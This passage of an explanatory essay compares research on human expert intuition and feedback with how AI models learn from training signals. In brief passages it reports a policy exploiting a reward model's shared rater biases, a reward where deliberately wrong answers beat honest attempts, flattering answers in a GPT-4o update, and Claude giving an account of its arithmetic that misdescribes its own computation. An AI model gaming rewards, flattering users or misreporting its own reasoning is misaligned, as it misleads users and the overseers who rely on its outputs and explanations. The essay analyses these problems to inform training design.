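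The remedies differ, so a developer who knows only that a system fails in use does not know what to change. More examples could help with random errors in labels, but more pairs with red boxes would be useless. The goblin habit fits the row on partial overlap because some of the model's own outputs became training examples.

The first two rows also show that a machine can fail to learn the right rule even in a kind environment. The network that classified stars and moons relied on the wrong cue without making errors. In the parity task, the wrong labels favoured no particular rule, so the environment was kind in Hogarth and colleagues' sense. Those labels could still prevent a network from finding the right rule.

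### What may depend on being human

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation for harmful feedback involves attention to the self, and there is little reason to expect the same mechanism in a reward model or an image classifier. Feedback can harm machines too, but the known causes are different. For instance, Tan and colleagues' log penalty reduced accuracy because a deliberately wrong answer could earn more reward than an honest attempt. The human average of 0.41 standard deviations therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a new reward would help a model.

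People and machines also differ in how much experience they need. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Someone who watches an annotator choose a large blue box over a small red one may understand at once that colour is irrelevant, whereas a network may memorise that pair as an exception. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but this does not change their weights. Developers therefore cannot infer how long to train a model from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that people improved after one round of feedback.

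The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as balancing on a bicycle does. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider must know how drivers in that place treat cyclists.

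These kinds raise different problems for a language model. If an expert writes down what was previously unstated, the model can train on it. A chat assistant doesn't need physical skills such as riding a bicycle, but a robot may have to learn such skills through its own sensors and motors. Collective knowledge is the hardest to assess. Much text describes social conventions, and models follow many of them well. But conventions change, and a model whose weights stay fixed does not take part in a community as its members do. An assistant that learned from old conversations which words are supportive might keep using them after people begin to find them patronising.

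### What designers can do with a model

A developer can save a model, train one copy with immediate ratings and another with hindsight ratings, and compare them. The same method can test whether the order of examples matters, as in experiments on curricula. Højmark and colleagues made 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint. Studies of people cannot use this design, because psychologists cannot copy a volunteer or return them to the state they were in before training.

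A designer can also collect evidence about choices that the learner would not have made. Hogarth and colleagues describe the hot stove effect, in which people avoid an option after an early bad result and so never learn whether that result was typical. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because a policy that learns from its own outputs may stop producing a kind of answer that did badly at first. The designer can make the model try that kind of answer again or supply examples of it.

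Neither people nor models reliably explain their own decisions. Kahneman and Klein warn researchers not to expect accurate explanations from decision-makers. The studies of nurses dealt with this by asking about specific cases and then checking the reported cues with nurses elsewhere. A model's explanation has an additional weakness, because the model learned from human text how people usually explain things. For example, Claude said it carried the one, which is the method taught in school but a poor description of Claude's own computation.

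Researchers can look inside a model to check its explanation, as Nikankin and colleagues did with arithmetic. This can reveal cues that no interview would uncover, but it does not always give a simple answer.

Research on human inconsistency also helps explain what a reward model does. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used 11 personality scales to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements, then tested the model and the clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time.

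A reward model also imitates human judgements. It can therefore smooth out random variation, such as a rater's lapse of attention, and may be more consistent than any one rater, but it cannot remove a preference for long answers that most raters share. A policy trained against the reward model then produces answers that exploit this preference, a problem that Goldberg's clinicians did not face.

### Training "machine intuition"

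*Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) cites Kahneman and Klein for the idea that people develop expert intuition when experience exposes useful regularities and provides feedback. The paper's model reads a description of a situation and gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, without writing out any reasoning. It might judge, for example, whether an action on a checkout page is irreversible.

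The training had three stages. The model first learned from labelled judgements, then learned to represent related inputs in similar ways, and finally learned from the results of actions in simulated environments. In the last stage, simulations and exact calculations produced a distribution of outcomes for every candidate action, and a proper scoring rule rewarded the model for matching it. These included actions the model would not have chosen, whereas the hiring manager never saw how rejected applicants would have performed.

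The second stage raised accuracy on rephrased questions from 75.7% to 85.9%. The third raised accuracy on a fixed set of simulated tasks from 50.6% to 64.8%. These gains are substantial, but the third stage also let the encoder, the part of the model that reads the situation, see the questions, so outcome feedback may not account for the whole gain on the simulated tasks. Better accuracy also does not show which cues the model uses, or whether simulated outcomes match those in real applications.

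Ding and colleagues work for AgentBull, which released the model and therefore has a commercial interest in presenting machine intuition as a distinct and useful capability. The weights are open, so others can test the company's claims. Even if those tests succeed, they will not show that the psychology was necessary, because proper scoring rules and simulated outcomes are standard tools in machine learning, and the company could have combined them without drawing on Kahneman and Klein's work.

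### Human accounts as a design guide

The best argument for using the human research is that people already take part in training. When raters compare answers for RLHF, Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to them. A rater who judges medical advice all day and never learns which answers were right is much like an emergency-room doctor who rarely finds out how patients fared. With practice, the rater may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Developers could check a sample of answers and tell raters the results, or ask them to judge only subjects in which they have had good feedback.

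The human research also supports the mathematical result that more data of the same kind cannot make up for missing cases. Designers can use Hogarth and colleagues' scheme to check quickly for such gaps before training starts. This requires no access to the model's internals and little knowledge of machine learning.

The case against the scheme is that it explains failures much better than it predicts them. Almost any failure will fit one of its four wicked categories once someone knows what went wrong. The scheme does not indicate which cue a model will learn, how strongly the model will rely on it, or what will replace it after a correction. Lamparth and colleagues trained and tested a small chat model and found that a length penalty made it less accurate on trivia questions, which nothing in the research on hiring or weather forecasting would have led a developer to expect.

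Experiments on models are also often easier to control than experiments on people. If a developer wants to know whether delayed ratings reduce flattery, training two copies of the model, one with delayed ratings and one without, gives better evidence than any study of how humans learn. Human research is more useful for deciding what to test. In a passage Commoncog quotes from his book, Hogarth asks whether self-fulfilling prophecies or other actions could have compromised the feedback. That question would have given OpenAI a reason to suspect the thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update, since a flattering answer can earn a good rating. OpenAI would still have needed a test for sycophancy to measure how much harm the ratings had done.
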